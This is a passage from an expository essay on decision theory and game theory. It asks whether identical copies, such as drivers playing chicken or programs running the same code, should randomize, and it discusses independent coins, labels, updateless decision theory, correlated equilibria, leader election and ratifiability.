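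A small increase in the common probability p of going straight affects the driver's payoff in two ways. The driver's own extra chance of going straight changes the payoff at a rate of 0.2 − p. The copy's extra chance changes it at a rate of −p, since the copy's going straight hurts the driver only when the driver goes straight too. At p = 0.1 the two rates are +0.1 and −0.1, so they cancel. The first rate is zero at the Nash probability of 0.2. Causal and evidential evaluation disagree about probabilities too, because causal evaluation includes only the first rate and so still favours going straight at p = 0.1.

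The same curve can arise with only one person. *The absent minded driver* describes a motorist who passes two intersections but can't tell them apart or remember whether he has already passed one. He gets 0 if he leaves the road at the first, 4 if he leaves at the second, and 1 if he continues past both. Always leaving therefore gets him 0, and always continuing gets him 1. He can get 4 only by acting differently at two intersections that look the same to him. If he continues with probability p at each, he expects p² + 4p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 2/3 with a value of 4/3. This is the formula for Schwarz's puzzle, with p as the probability of option 2. The p² arises because he uses the same rule at both intersections, and nobody would say that, when making his plan, he should treat himself at the second intersection as a separate player whose behaviour is fixed.

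### The Platonia dilemma

In Hofstadter's best-known case for throwing a die, an oil trillionaire named S. N. Platonia writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to whoever sends him a telegram, provided exactly one of them does. The players don't know who the others are, and Platonia will withdraw the offer if anyone tries to find out.

Deterministic copies always fail because either all twenty send a telegram or none does. But if each independently sends one with probability p, the chance that exactly one telegram arrives is 20p(1 − p)¹⁹. Tohmé and Viglizzo find the peak of the general formula for n players by setting its derivative to zero, which reduces to 1 − p = (n − 1)p. The best common probability is therefore 1/n, at which the players send one telegram on average.

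With p = 1/20, the probability that exactly one telegram arrives is 0.377. The probability that none arrives is 0.358, and the probability that two or more arrive is 0.264. Each player has just under a 2% chance of winning, worth about $19 million on average. In larger groups, the chance of exactly one telegram is only slightly lower. Hofstadter notes that it approaches 1/e, or just under 37%, as the number of players grows, although each player's own chance of winning shrinks.

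Many people objected to Hofstadter that a player whose die comes up bad has no chance of winning and so might as well send a telegram anyway. If the other nineteen obey their dice, a player who always sends one wins if all nineteen stay out, which happens 37.7% of the time. That is twenty times the chance of a player who obeys the die. Tohmé and Viglizzo show that the dice plan is far from a Nash equilibrium, since every equilibrium of this game has at least one player who is certain to send. The only equilibrium in which all the players use the same strategy is for all twenty to send, and then nobody wins.

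Hofstadter replies that someone who ignores a bad roll never decided to abide by the die. If the players are copies, this reply has some force, because a procedure that ignores bad rolls does so in all twenty players, which amounts to always sending the telegram. But it doesn't remove the temptation for a player who sees a bad roll and thinks of the other nineteen as fixed. For players who don't trust themselves, Hofstadter imagines a button that rolls a die and then immediately and irrevocably sends the telegram or doesn't, which leaves them nothing to decide after the roll.

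The two-player condition only partly carries over to larger groups. Suppose n copies would each get R if they all took the best single action. If each has a small probability of deviating, there will usually be one deviator or none, so a little mixing helps if the players' average payoff with exactly one deviator is higher than R. This is true in the Platonia dilemma, where one telegram is better than none. Mixing between two players helps only if this condition holds, but in larger groups a better outcome may require several deviators. A small probability of deviating can then lower the expected payoff even though a larger one would raise it, so it is necessary to check the expected payoff across the full range of probabilities.

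Sometimes randomizing doesn't help, even though the players would be better off if they took different actions from each other. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) describes ten robots that each choose between three actions. They get a reward of 1 if they all choose the first action, and slightly more if they divide up in the right way. When the extra reward is small enough, the best common strategy is for every robot to choose the first action, because robots randomizing independently would miss the right division too often for the extra reward to make up for it.

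### Superrational mixed profiles

Tohmé and Viglizzo turn Hofstadter's remarks about dice into a general definition. A profile is a list of strategies, one for each player. A profile of mixed strategies is superrational if all the players use the same mixed strategy and no other mixed strategy would give any of them a higher expected payoff if they all used it. Under this definition, both drivers in the running example go straight with probability 0.1, and every player in the Platonia dilemma sends with probability 1/20.

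They prove in two steps that every symmetric game has at least one such profile. First, if all the players use the same mixed strategy, they all have the same expected payoff, so they agree about which common strategy is best. Second, that payoff varies continuously with the probabilities, and the set of possible probabilities is closed and bounded, which means that it includes its edges and doesn't go on forever. A continuous function on such a set always reaches a highest value. The strategy that reaches it may be a single action, as in the second chicken game.

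Symmetry matters for the first step. Tohmé and Viglizzo's example is the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet. Each gets 2 if they meet at their preferred event, 1 if they meet at the other, and 0 if they miss each other. If both choose boxing with the same probability, they disagree about what that probability should be. Tohmé and Viglizzo put the players' best probabilities at 1/3 and 2/3, but these are the worst ones, because the payoff curves open upward, as in the matching game. The boxing fan does best at 1 and the ballet fan at 0. No common probability is best for both, so the paper's conclusion is still correct.

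Roemer treats the same story as a symmetric game by describing the actions differently. His players choose between "my favourite" and "your favourite", so both can follow the same rule even though they prefer different events. With Tohmé and Viglizzo's payoffs, the best common rule is to choose one's own favourite half the time, which gives each player 0.75 on average. That is less than the 1 that the worse-off player gets when they meet. So the way the actions are labelled can affect whether a best common strategy exists and how much each player gets from it.

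A game can also have more than one best common strategy. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) calls the same idea "co-action" and claims that the co-action equilibrium has the advantage over the Nash equilibrium of being unique. This is true for most payoffs but not for the matching game, where both ends of the curve give a payoff of 1. Copies can deal with this by using the same tie-breaking rule, but players who are merely like-minded can lose much of their payoff if they choose at random between equally good actions. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, calculates that with two such actions, two players can lose half of their payoff, and ten players can be left with 1/512 of it.

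Istrate also shows that the best common strategy can be hard to find. With two actions, it is at the top of a parabola. With many actions, the payoff is still quadratic in the probabilities, but it may have many separate peaks. Istrate proves that even for two players, deciding whether some common mixed strategy yields at least a given payoff is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Tohmé and Viglizzo's result guarantees that a best common strategy exists, but in a large game copies may have to settle for a good one.

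## Do the copies need separate coins, or is another difference enough?

The average of 0.81 depends on coins that can land differently. The duplicates in Schwarz's puzzle have no such coins, as one of his readers noticed. If the drivers in the running example share a coin and go straight with probability 0.1, they both swerve 90% of the time and crash the other 10%. Each then averages 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, less than the 0.8 they get by always swerving.

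A driver gains 0.2 by going straight instead of swerving, but loses the whole payoff of 1 in a crash. So whatever coins or signals the drivers use, their average is:

average payoff = 0.8 + 0.2p − k

Here p is how often a driver goes straight, averaged over the two drivers, and k is the probability of a crash. With a shared coin, k equals p, because either both drivers go straight or neither does. With independent coins, k is p². To reach the average of 0.9, the drivers need p = 1/2 and k = 0.

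### Coins that turn out to be shared

Most programs get their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a formula that turns a starting number (the seed) into a long sequence that looks random. Two generators with the same formula and seed produce the same sequence. If someone copies a running program along with the state of its generator, both copies will draw the same numbers, so they don't have separate coins. Neither copy can detect this from its own numbers, because they still look random.

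Real machines sometimes generate the same random numbers when they are supposed to be independent. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker, 2021) cites a finding that more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices had generated the same SSH keys, the random numbers that secure remote logins. It also cites a finding that 1 in 172 RSA certificates online had a key that shared a factor with another certificate's key, which makes both keys easy to break.

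In the running example, even a small risk that the drivers' random generators share a seed can make randomizing worse than always swerving. Suppose the generators have the same seed with probability c and are independent otherwise. The chance of a crash is then cp + (1 − c)p², so the average payoff is 0.8 + (0.2 − c)p − (1 − c)p². If c is 0.2 or more, the drivers should always swerve. If c is 0.1, the best p falls to about 0.056 and the average payoff to about 0.803. Drivers who don't know about the risk and keep p at 0.1 do worse than if they always swerved when c exceeds 1/9.

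We can treat the coin as a device in the driver's surroundings rather than as part of the decision procedure. A procedure that outputs "straight with probability 0.1" still needs something to turn that into an action. We can also describe it as a procedure that reads a number between 0 and 1 from a device and goes straight if the number is below 0.1. Described this way, it is deterministic, since the same reading always leads to the same action. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, similarly define identical players as players that produce the same output when they get the same input and the same random bits.

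Independent coins therefore help copies by giving them different inputs. This can work even in a deterministic universe. Schwarz's duplicates can't get different inputs because their environments are also duplicates, but two ordinary cars with the same software differ in their electrical noise, the dust on their sensors and their positions on the road. If a coin is only a way of getting different inputs, some other difference might work better.

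### Labels

Suppose one driver sees the label "first" on its dashboard and the other sees "second". Both drivers still run the same procedure, but it can now assign an action to each label, and there are four deterministic ways to do so.

| Action if "first" | Action if "second" | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | Swerve | 0.8 |
| Go straight | Go straight | 0 |
| Go straight | Swerve | 0.9 |
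| Swerve | Go straight | 0.9 |

Drivers who choose the best policy pick one of the last two maps, and a fixed tie-breaking rule makes both drivers pick the same one. They don't need a coin, and they get all of the possible gain.

The labels also remove the instability that arises when a driver evaluates actions causally against a deterministic copy. Each driver's choice still looks best after it is made, because the pair is now in a Nash equilibrium that unlabelled copies can't reach.

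In the running example, one driver gets 1 and the other gets 0.8, but neither is worse off than if both always swerved. In other versions of chicken, the driver who has to swerve alone loses a lot, so an agent that already knows its label is "second" may prefer a procedure that ignored labels. An agent that hasn't yet seen its label, and thinks either is equally likely, wants the map with the highest average payoff.

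### Wei Dai's two copies

A decision procedure can fail to use the labels it is given. Wei Dai found this problem in his own updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent considers what its output would imply for every place where the same computation runs. In his example, a powerful being called Omega copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

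In the original version of the theory, UDT 1, the agent takes its input and asks which output would be best for that input. The copy with the number 1 therefore considers choosing A, and has to work out what this implies about the copy with the number 2. Dai considered two possible answers:

- Choosing A implies that the other copy also chooses A. By symmetry, choosing B implies that it chooses B. Both options then seem to be worth nothing.
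- Choosing A implies that the other copy chooses B. By symmetry, choosing B implies that it chooses A. Both options then seem to be worth $10, so the agent may as well take A. But the copy with the number 2 goes through the same reasoning and takes A too, and they get nothing.

In Dai's solution, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a map from inputs to outputs before it considers its own input. It lists all the possible maps, works out how good each would be if every copy used it, picks the best, and then applies that map to its own input. There are four maps here, as in the table for the drivers, and the two that send the copies to different options each pay $10. Both copies break the tie in the same way, so one takes A and the other takes B.

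Some readers thought that Dai had given up on UDT 1 too easily, because the copies receive different numbers, which makes the appeal to symmetry questionable. One of them constructed a UDT 1 agent that succeeds because the copy with the number 1 believes that choosing A leads to the good outcome and choosing B to the bad one, while the copy with the number 2 believes the reverse. Another reader called this cheating, because whoever writes those beliefs into the agent has already chosen the map from numbers to choices. The example still shows that UDT 1 can succeed, but only if two separate calculations happen to produce compatible choices. UDT 1.1 ensures that the choices are compatible by doing one calculation for both inputs.

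### Labels have to mean the same thing to both

Any tie-breaking rule works if both agents use it, so copies don't need to work out whether "1 takes A" is more natural than "2 takes A". Agents with different code do, and they might still choose different rules even if both reason perfectly well about which is best. For example, Dai's readers discussed a version in which Omega labels the agents ♠ and ♣ instead of 1 and 2. Two different programs may have no common way of ordering these symbols.

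Even copies can misread their labels. If each driver independently misreads its label with probability e, they crash with probability e(1 − e) and average 0.9 − e(1 − e). At e = 0.1 the average is 0.81, the same as with independent coins, so labels do better than coins as long as each driver misreads its label less than 10% of the time. If the drivers still follow their labels at e = 0.2, they average 0.74, and both would do better to ignore the labels and swerve.

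### Owners and intruders

Animals of the same species may use labels too. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) model a contest in which each animal can escalate or display. An animal that displays retreats if the other escalates. The winner gains V, and an injured animal loses D. If both display, each has an equal chance of winning and averages V/2. If both escalate, each averages (V − D)/2. When D is greater than V, this is a game of chicken in which escalating corresponds to going straight.

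They look for an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that if the whole population uses it, no rare mutant with a different strategy does better. If nothing distinguishes the animals, the stable strategy is to escalate with probability V/D. With V = 4 and D = 10, each animal escalates 40% of the time and gets an average payoff of 1.2.

But suppose that one animal found the resource and the other arrived later, and that both know which is which. Maynard Smith and Parker show that the mixed strategy is then no longer stable, even if owners and intruders want the resource equally and fight equally well. The two stable strategies are now "escalate if you are the owner, retreat if you are the intruder" and the reverse. If all the animals follow the same one of these rules, they win half their contests and never fight, so they average 2 in the example. Against the first rule, a mutant that always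 escalates wins 4 when it is the owner but averages −3 when it is the intruder, so it averages 0.5 overall.

Two animals that always displayed would also average 2, so in this game the role doesn't improve on the average from the best single action. But it does add stability. In a population where every animal displays, a mutant that escalates gets 4 from each contest, and its descendants spread. A designer who controls every copy doesn't have this problem.

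Maynard Smith and Parker assume that the genes for the strategy are independent of whatever decides an animal's role, so the same animal may be an owner one day and an intruder the next. This makes their rule very similar to the map that UDT 1.1 selects, except that evolution does the selecting. They also find that the animals must be able to tell which role they have. If two animals differ in size but neither knows which is larger, the difference can't affect their strategies. If their information is imperfect, some contests will escalate.

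### Using the program's own text

If programs can read each other's code before they act, they can look for a label in it. One proposal from an online discussion has each program calculate a hash of its own code and a hash of its opponent's. A hash is a number that a fixed formula produces from a text, and even a small change to the text usually changes the number completely. If the sum of the two hashes is odd, the program with the higher hash gets the better role. Otherwise, the program with the lower hash gets it. Using the sum this way stops a programmer from getting the better role simply by finding a program with a very high hash.

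In the game under discussion, if two programs chose differently, one got 2 cookies and the other got 1. If they chose the same, both got nothing. The plan was supposed to earn an average of 1.5 against another program using it. In the running example, it would earn 0.9.

Exact copies have the same text, so they have the same hash. The author proposed putting a random string of comments in each program, which changes its hash but not what it does. Another reader asked why the programs shouldn't start with a coin flip instead. The proposal still depends on independent coins, but someone tosses them when writing the programs, and both programs can read the results before they act. If each driver could see only their own coin, the drivers would get 0.81 instead of 0.9.

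The plan works less well with programs that are similar but not identical. One program might use a different rule to pick the better role, such as the parity of some digit of pi. Each program's method would be good on its own, but the two would give conflicting answers about half the time.

### Aumann's private signals

Players can also get their labels from an outside device. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses the version of chicken in which a driver gets much less from swerving alone than when both swerve, with T = 7, R = 6, S = 2 and P = 0. Both drivers average 4⅔ in its mixed Nash equilibrium, and in the other two equilibria one gets 7 and the other 2.

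Suppose a device picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both swerve, only the first driver goes straight, or only the second does. It then gives each driver only their own instruction. If both obey, they never crash, and each averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5.

Neither driver has a reason to disobey. A driver who hears "go straight" knows that the other heard "swerve", so she gets 7 by going straight and 6 by swerving. A driver who hears "swerve" thinks it equally likely that the other heard "swerve" or "go straight", so she averages (6 + 2)/2 = 4 by swerving and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by going straight. Aumann calls an arrangement like this a correlated equilibrium: no player can gain by departing from the suggestions if the others follow them.

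The signals have to be private because the device sometimes tells both drivers to swerve. If it announced those instructions aloud, each driver would expect the other to swerve and would go straight to get 7 instead of 6. Public announcements can only support the three Nash equilibria or a lottery among them, and no such lottery gives both drivers more than 4⅔.

Copies who evaluate whole policies wouldn't want this device, because they can get 6 each by always swerving. It helps drivers who treat each other's behaviour as fixed, because each of them would go straight if they knew the other was going to swerve. In the running example, copies do better with a device, but a public one is enough, such as a traffic light that shows green to one road and red to the other. Each driver knows what the other sees, exactly one goes straight, and they average 0.9.

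A traffic light works only because the two roads get different signals. If both copies see the same random signal and then flip independent coins, with a probability of going straight that depends on the signal, they do no better than with independent coins alone. For each signal, both copies use the same probability, and no shared probability gives an average payoff above 0.81, so the average across all signals can't exceed 0.81 either.

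*Exchangeable Equilibria, Part I* (2013) develops this idea for players who are copies of one agent and perform identical experiments, such as flipping identical coins that may land differently. It shows that any symmetric game with an asymmetric Nash equilibrium, such as chicken, has symmetric-looking correlated equilibria that these players can't reach unless something breaks the symmetry. In Aumann's example, each driver goes straight a third of the time. Players who performed identical experiments and went straight that often would crash at least one time in nine. Aumann's drivers never crash, because his device is designed to send them different signals.

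A coin that both players see can still be useful if they already have labels. Aumann describes a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets nothing. If the players watch a single toss and let it decide which of them defects, each averages 3. They can do this because one knows that it is the row player and the other knows that it is the column player. The labels make the players act differently, and the coin gives each an equal chance of the better role. (It isn't an equilibrium, since the player who is supposed to cooperate would gain by defecting.)

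### Electing a leader by coin flips

Copies without labels can create them if they have independent coins and can exchange messages. In Itai and Rodeh's program for a ring of processors, when *a* processors remain, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*. Every candidate then sends a message around the ring, so all the processors can count the candidates. If there is exactly one, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they remain for the next round, and if there are none, the same processors try again.

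With two drivers, each becomes a candidate with probability one half. Half the time there is exactly one candidate, who goes straight. Otherwise they repeat the procedure, so they need two rounds on average. For larger groups, Itai and Rodeh prove that the average approaches about 2.44 rounds as the ring grows, although each round takes longer because the messages have further to travel.

No number of rounds guarantees that the drivers will choose a leader, and they may have little time before they collide. Suppose they have time for a fixed number of rounds, and go back to separate coins with p = 0.1 if they still haven't chosen a leader.

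| Rounds available | Chance of no leader | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.810 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.855 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.878 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.889 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.900 |

If there is no deadline but each round lowers the drivers' payoffs, an election is worth holding as long as a round lowers each driver's payoff by less than 0.045. Two rounds then lower it by less than 0.09, the difference between an average payoff of 0.9 and one of 0.81.

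The drivers can also save rounds by drawing more random bits in each. If they each draw a ten-bit number and exchange them, they tie only once in 1,024 attempts on average, and otherwise the driver with the higher number goes straight. Patil and colleagues use this method for artificial agents that run copies of a single learned policy. Each agent broadcasts a random number, and the agents are ranked by their numbers. In a game that rewards two agents only if they choose different actions, the agents succeeded every time with the ranking and about half the time without it. In a simulated battle game, Patil and colleagues replaced the ranking with ordinary random noise inside the network, and the agents won none of their games. The random numbers were useful because every agent could work out the same order from them.

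With more than two copies, some can share a coin. Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that if the copies communicate by posting anonymous messages on a common board, they can eventually elect a leader exactly when at least one random source feeds a single copy. Five copies with three on one source and two on another would fail, because every copy shares its source with another copy that always posts the same messages. Private channels between the copies would let them succeed. Each copy in the pair matches with one of the three, those two matched copies from the larger group drop out, and the one left over becomes the leader. In general, private channels guarantee success only if the sizes of the groups have no common factor greater than 1. Two drivers need separate sources with either form of communication.

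Copies that play repeatedly don't need a separate channel, because they can see what happened in earlier games. They can randomize until they happen to act differently, then use that difference to tell themselves apart and take turns going straight. In the running example, their long-run average payoff approaches 0.9. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes a similar plan for a game in which two players must choose the same one of three equally good colours. By choosing a colour at random in the first round, they can reach a long-run average of 12 points, the highest payoff in the game.

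### Would timeless decision theorists randomize?

These kinds of randomness are easy to confuse, as a 2010 online argument about chicken shows. It concerned timeless decision theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an agent should choose as if it determined the output of every computation identical to its own. One participant thought such an agent would swerve against a copy, because the only possible outcomes were 0 each and −10 each. Another asked whether a correlated equilibrium would do better, and argued that even without one, a mixed Nash equilibrium could beat both players swerving. If so, timeless agents would do worse than causal ones.

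The first participant and the critic disagreed partly because they used different payoffs. The first participant used those from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, under which copies should never go straight. No correlated equilibrium beats mutual swerving under those payoffs either, because the pair's total is never more than 0. The critic's game can't have been chicken in the sense of T > R ≥ S > P, because mixed Nash play never beats mutual swerving there. The critic's claim can be true only if a lone swerver gets more than R.

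The defender then said that timeless agents would find the correlated equilibrium if they had a source of randomness, but soon withdrew this because the source would have to be public and they had no public source. Someone suggested using the digits of pi, which raised the question of how the agents would agree on a digit. Exact copies would pick the same digit automatically, but they would then read the same number and do the same thing. The digits of pi would therefore be a shared coin, which is no use to them without labels.

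A third participant pointed out that each agent needs its own independent source of randomness. A timeless agent that has one can randomize against its copy, as long as its options include probabilities as well as the two actions. The agent that was certain to swerve had considered only "straight" and "swerve".

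## Would an expected utility maximiser ever choose to flip a coin?

A driver that treats the other driver's behaviour as fixed never does better by randomizing than by taking its best action, however many actions it has.

Suppose the actions have expected utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, the highest of which is M, and a random device selects them with probabilities π₁, π₂, …, πₙ. The expected utility of using the device is:

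π₁u₁ + π₂u₂ + … + πₙuₙ ≤ π₁M + π₂M + … + πₙM = M

The two sides are equal only if every action the device might select is worth M. So a mixture is among the best options only when all its actions tie for best, and then the agent would do just as well to take any of them without the device. Under causal evaluation, an agent never strictly prefers flipping a coin to taking the best action directly.

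Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, traces this conclusion to Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory that requires a lottery to be worth the probability-weighted average of its parts. But the proof also assumes that each action's value stays the same whatever probabilities the agent chooses. Under evidential evaluation, that assumption fails when the other driver is a copy.

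### The temptation to go straight

Suppose both drivers have independent coins and go straight with probability 0.1, the best probability for them to share. Going straight is then worth 0.9 to a driver and swerving 0.8, so a selfish driver would rather go straight for certain than flip its coin, which has an expected value of 0.81.

| Driver's probability of going straight | Expected payoff if the copy stays at 0.1 | Expected payoff if the copy uses the same probability |
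|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

Causal evaluation uses the middle column, where the payoff rises with the probability of going straight and is highest at 1. Evidential evaluation of whole policies uses the right-hand column, where the payoff peaks when the probability of going straight is 0.1. An agent that scores policies evidentially therefore strictly prefers flipping a coin with that bias to either action. It still maximises expected utility, but the score for 0.1 is higher than the weighted average of the scores for 0 and 1, which is 0.72.

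The driver that abandons its coin and always goes straight gains 0.09, and its copy loses the same amount. The copy still goes straight 10% of the time, but now it crashes whenever it does, so its average falls from 0.81 to 0.72. The pair's total stays at 1.62. One driver's deviation leaves the total unchanged whenever the best common probability is strictly between 0 and 1. At that probability, a small change by both drivers doesn't affect the total, and both contribute equally to the effect, so a change by one driver doesn't affect it either. Copies that shared the goal of maximising the total would therefore have no reason to deviate.

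### Should a driver obey its coin?

With independent coins, a driver learns nothing about its copy from its own flip, so going straight is still worth 0.9 and swerving 0.8. The driver would follow the coin if it came up "straight", but when it comes up "swerve", which happens 90% of the time, the driver could gain 0.1 by going straight anyway. But as in the Platonia dilemma, its copy would also ignore "swerve", and they would crash.

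Causal evaluation ranks the actions the same way before and after the flip, so the driver never had a reason to swerve and hasn't changed its mind. At the Nash probability of 0.2, both actions are worth 0.8, so the driver has no reason to obey or disobey its coin.

Evidential evaluation can support obeying the coin after the flip, whichever way it lands. Suppose the driver sees "swerve" but considers going straight. The copy runs the same procedure, so it would also ignore "swerve" and go straight however its coin landed. Disobeying therefore scores 0, while obeying scores 0.8. If the driver sees "straight", disobeying scores 0.8, while obeying scores 0.9 because the copy's coin probably came up "swerve".

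This reasoning requires the driver to have some doubt about whether it will obey its coin. If it is certain that it and its copy will follow their coins, it would take disobeying as a sign of a fault in its own car, which is no evidence of a fault in the copy's. Evidential evaluation would then give the actions the same scores as causal evaluation, 0.9 and 0.8.

Obeying the coin is harder to defend when both drivers see the same flip. A driver that evaluates its options causally and expects its copy to obey will prefer to swerve when both see "straight" and to go straight when both see "swerve", so it will always want to disobey. A driver that evaluates its options evidentially will also reject "straight", because obeying would mean a crash and disobeying would mean that both drivers swerve.

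### Ratifiable mixtures

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that agents should choose ratifiable acts. In *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, Halpern (2018) states the usual formal test. The agent supposes it has performed an act, updates its beliefs about the world accordingly, and then holds those beliefs fixed while comparing the act with the alternatives.

We can apply this test to a driver with an independent coin. If it supposes that it has settled on probability p, it must expect its copy to have settled on p too. Given that belief, any probability r of going straight has an expected utility of:

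0.8 + (0.2 − p)r

If p is below 0.2, the best r is 1, and if p is above 0.2, the best r is 0, so only p = 0.2 is ratifiable. An agent that makes only ratifiable choices will therefore flip a coin, but it will use the Nash probability and average 0.8 instead of 0.81. In Aumann's version of chicken, copies can get 6 each by always swerving, but they would average 4⅔ each if they made only ratifiable choices.

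Harper (1986), in *Mixed strategies and ratifiability in causal decision theory*, defended mixed choices as a way out of unstable problems. The standard example is "Death in Damascus", which Armendt (2019) retells in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo, and he will die if he is in the city listed in Death's appointment book, which was written weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions. Whichever city he chooses, he must expect the book to list it, and then the other city looks safer, so neither choice is ratifiable. Harper's answer was to toss a fair coin, since a 50–50 mixture is ratifiable.

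Armendt finds this plausible but warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it. The warning also applies to copies, because two deterministic drivers gain nothing from learning that they could have reached an equilibrium if they had been able to flip coins.

### Weak support for the mixture

A driver that has settled on 0.2 thinks every other probability, including 0 and 1, would do exactly as well. But if it had settled on any of those, it would think something else was better, so 0.2 is the only probability it can consistently choose. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, calls such a strategy "uniquely but weakly self-ratifying".

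Edward McClennen thought that playing against other rational agents required a different kind of reasoning from dealing with nature. Gibbard replied with an invented case that has no opponent. Suppose smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, and the gene also makes them reckless about smoking. The higher the probability of smoking someone adopts, the more likely she is to have the gene. At some probability, smoking and abstaining look equally good to her, and only that probability passes the test. The problem comes from choices that are evidence about things they can't affect, with or without another player.

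Gibbard was unsure what to conclude, but suggested that in games perhaps nobody needs to randomize. If Dick and Jane play a game whose only equilibrium is mixed, each might simply choose an action, as long as the other player has the right degree of uncertainty about that choice. This doesn't work for deterministic copies, because if Jane is Dick's duplicate, Dick finds out what she will do as soon as he chooses.

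Gibbard also gives a reason to distrust the evidential argument for 0.1. Imagine someone who is slow at arithmetic but always gets the right answer. She has won prizes of $58 and $67, and will collect them only if she marks the correct total on a list. She can truly say that if she is going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130. But it would be foolish for her to mark $130 just because she wants more money. Gibbard thinks agents should ask what would happen if they *were to* act some way, rather than what must be true if they *are going to*. A driver who picks 0.1 because "if I am going to settle on 0.1, so is my copy" seems to use the wrong kind of conditional.

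The prizewinner who acts on the conditional and marks $130 gets nothing, because the total was $125 all along, whereas the driver who settles on 0.1 correctly expects its copy to do the same. So the driver's reasoning isn't wishful thinking of the same sort. Gibbard could still deny that a correct expectation about the copy is a reason to choose 0.1, since the driver would do better to go straight against a copy that uses 0.1.

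### Deliberation that ends undecided

*A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer, 2015) examines Frank Arntzenius's proposal for how an agent might reach a mixed choice. Arntzenius holds that rational people shouldn't be able to foresee regretting their decisions, a principle he names after the singer Edith Piaf. He uses Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, in which an agent starts with some probability for each of its own acts. The agent raises the probability of acts that look better than its current overall expectation, updates its beliefs about the world, and repeats until nothing changes. The final probabilities are its mixed decision.

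Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives one updating rule of this kind. The new probability of an act is its old probability multiplied by its expected utility and divided by the agent's overall expectation. Suppose a driver with an independent coin starts with a 0.1 probability of going straight, which is the best probability for both copies to share. Going straight is worth 0.9 and the driver's overall expectation is 0.81, so the new probability is 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.81, or about 0.111. The next step raises it to about 0.122, and further steps move it towards 0.2. The copy goes through the same steps, so their average payoff falls from 0.81 towards 0.80.

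Joyce arrives at the same equilibrium from a claim about evidence. He argues that agents should act on their evaluations only after considering all the relevant information available to them, including what they are inclined to do. In an unstable problem, they reach that point only when the options have equal expected utility. They may then take either act or any mixture. On this view, the probability of 0.2 measures how strongly the driver leans towards going straight, and the driver doesn't need to flip a coin.

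Armendt thinks causal decision theory can also guide an agent that stops deliberating earlier, but all three philosophers could accept his practical advice, which is to "just pick" if you can see that deliberation would end in a tie. This may work for the man in Damascus, but it is risky for copies. Deterministic copies break ties in the same way, so both drivers might pick "straight". Each driver valued going straight at 0.8 only while it was unsure what they would both pick.

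### When the other player foresees the result

Plommer argues that Arntzenius scores some mixed choices incorrectly. The error depends on what a predictor can foresee. A copy with an independent coin is like a predictor who knows the probabilities an agent will choose but can't foresee how the coin will land. A copy with a shared coin is like a predictor who foresees the final act.

In Plommer's example, a game-show contestant chooses between boxes A and B. The host has put $100 in the box he predicts she won't open, and she gets an extra $10 for choosing A. On Arntzenius's method, she should choose A with probability 11/20. She then thinks the money is in A with probability 9/20, so A is worth $45 + $10 = $55, and B is also worth $55. On this method, the mixture is worth the average of the two, which is also $55.

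But if the host foresees which box she will actually open, she never gets the $100. She gets $10 when her coin selects A and nothing when it selects B, so the mixture is worth only $5.50. Given her beliefs, she would prefer to take either box for certain. Plommer compares the mistake to a bet on Tom and Tim, two brothers from an animal shelter who are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. Betting on either species for Tim is fair. But someone who agrees to bet that Tim is whichever species Tom is not will always lose.

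The same correction applies to drivers with a shared coin. Suppose a driver has settled on going straight with probability 0.2 and expects its copy to go straight with the same probability. Going straight for certain and swerving for certain are each worth 0.8, but the mixture is worth only 0.64, as before. So 0.2 isn't ratifiable after all, and neither is any other probability.

Plommer proves this for a wide class of problems with two unratifiable acts. If the strength of the evidence each act provides about the world doesn't depend on how the agent comes to perform it, then an agent that has chosen a mixture always prefers both acts to the mixture. Plommer concludes that ratifiability can't be a requirement of rationality in these problems, since no option meets it. He accepts Joyce's account of what the agent should believe, but denies that all mixtures are permissible. He leaves open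 how an agent could bring itself to carry out a choice that looks wrong as soon as it has made it. A deterministic driver that uses causal evaluation faces this difficulty if it swerves against its duplicate.

### Halpern's theorem

Halpern proves that a ratifiable option always exists if an agent with finitely many acts can choose any mixture of them, given two assumptions:

- **Randomizing costs nothing.** Whatever the state of the world, a mixture gives the outcome of each act with the probability it assigns to that act.
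- **Randomizing carries no evidence of its own.** An agent's beliefs after choosing a mixture are the weighted average of the beliefs it would have after choosing each act.

For a mixture that selects act a with probability α and act b otherwise, the assumption about evidence says that, for every state s:

Pr(s | mixture) = α Pr(s | a) + (1 − α) Pr(s | b)

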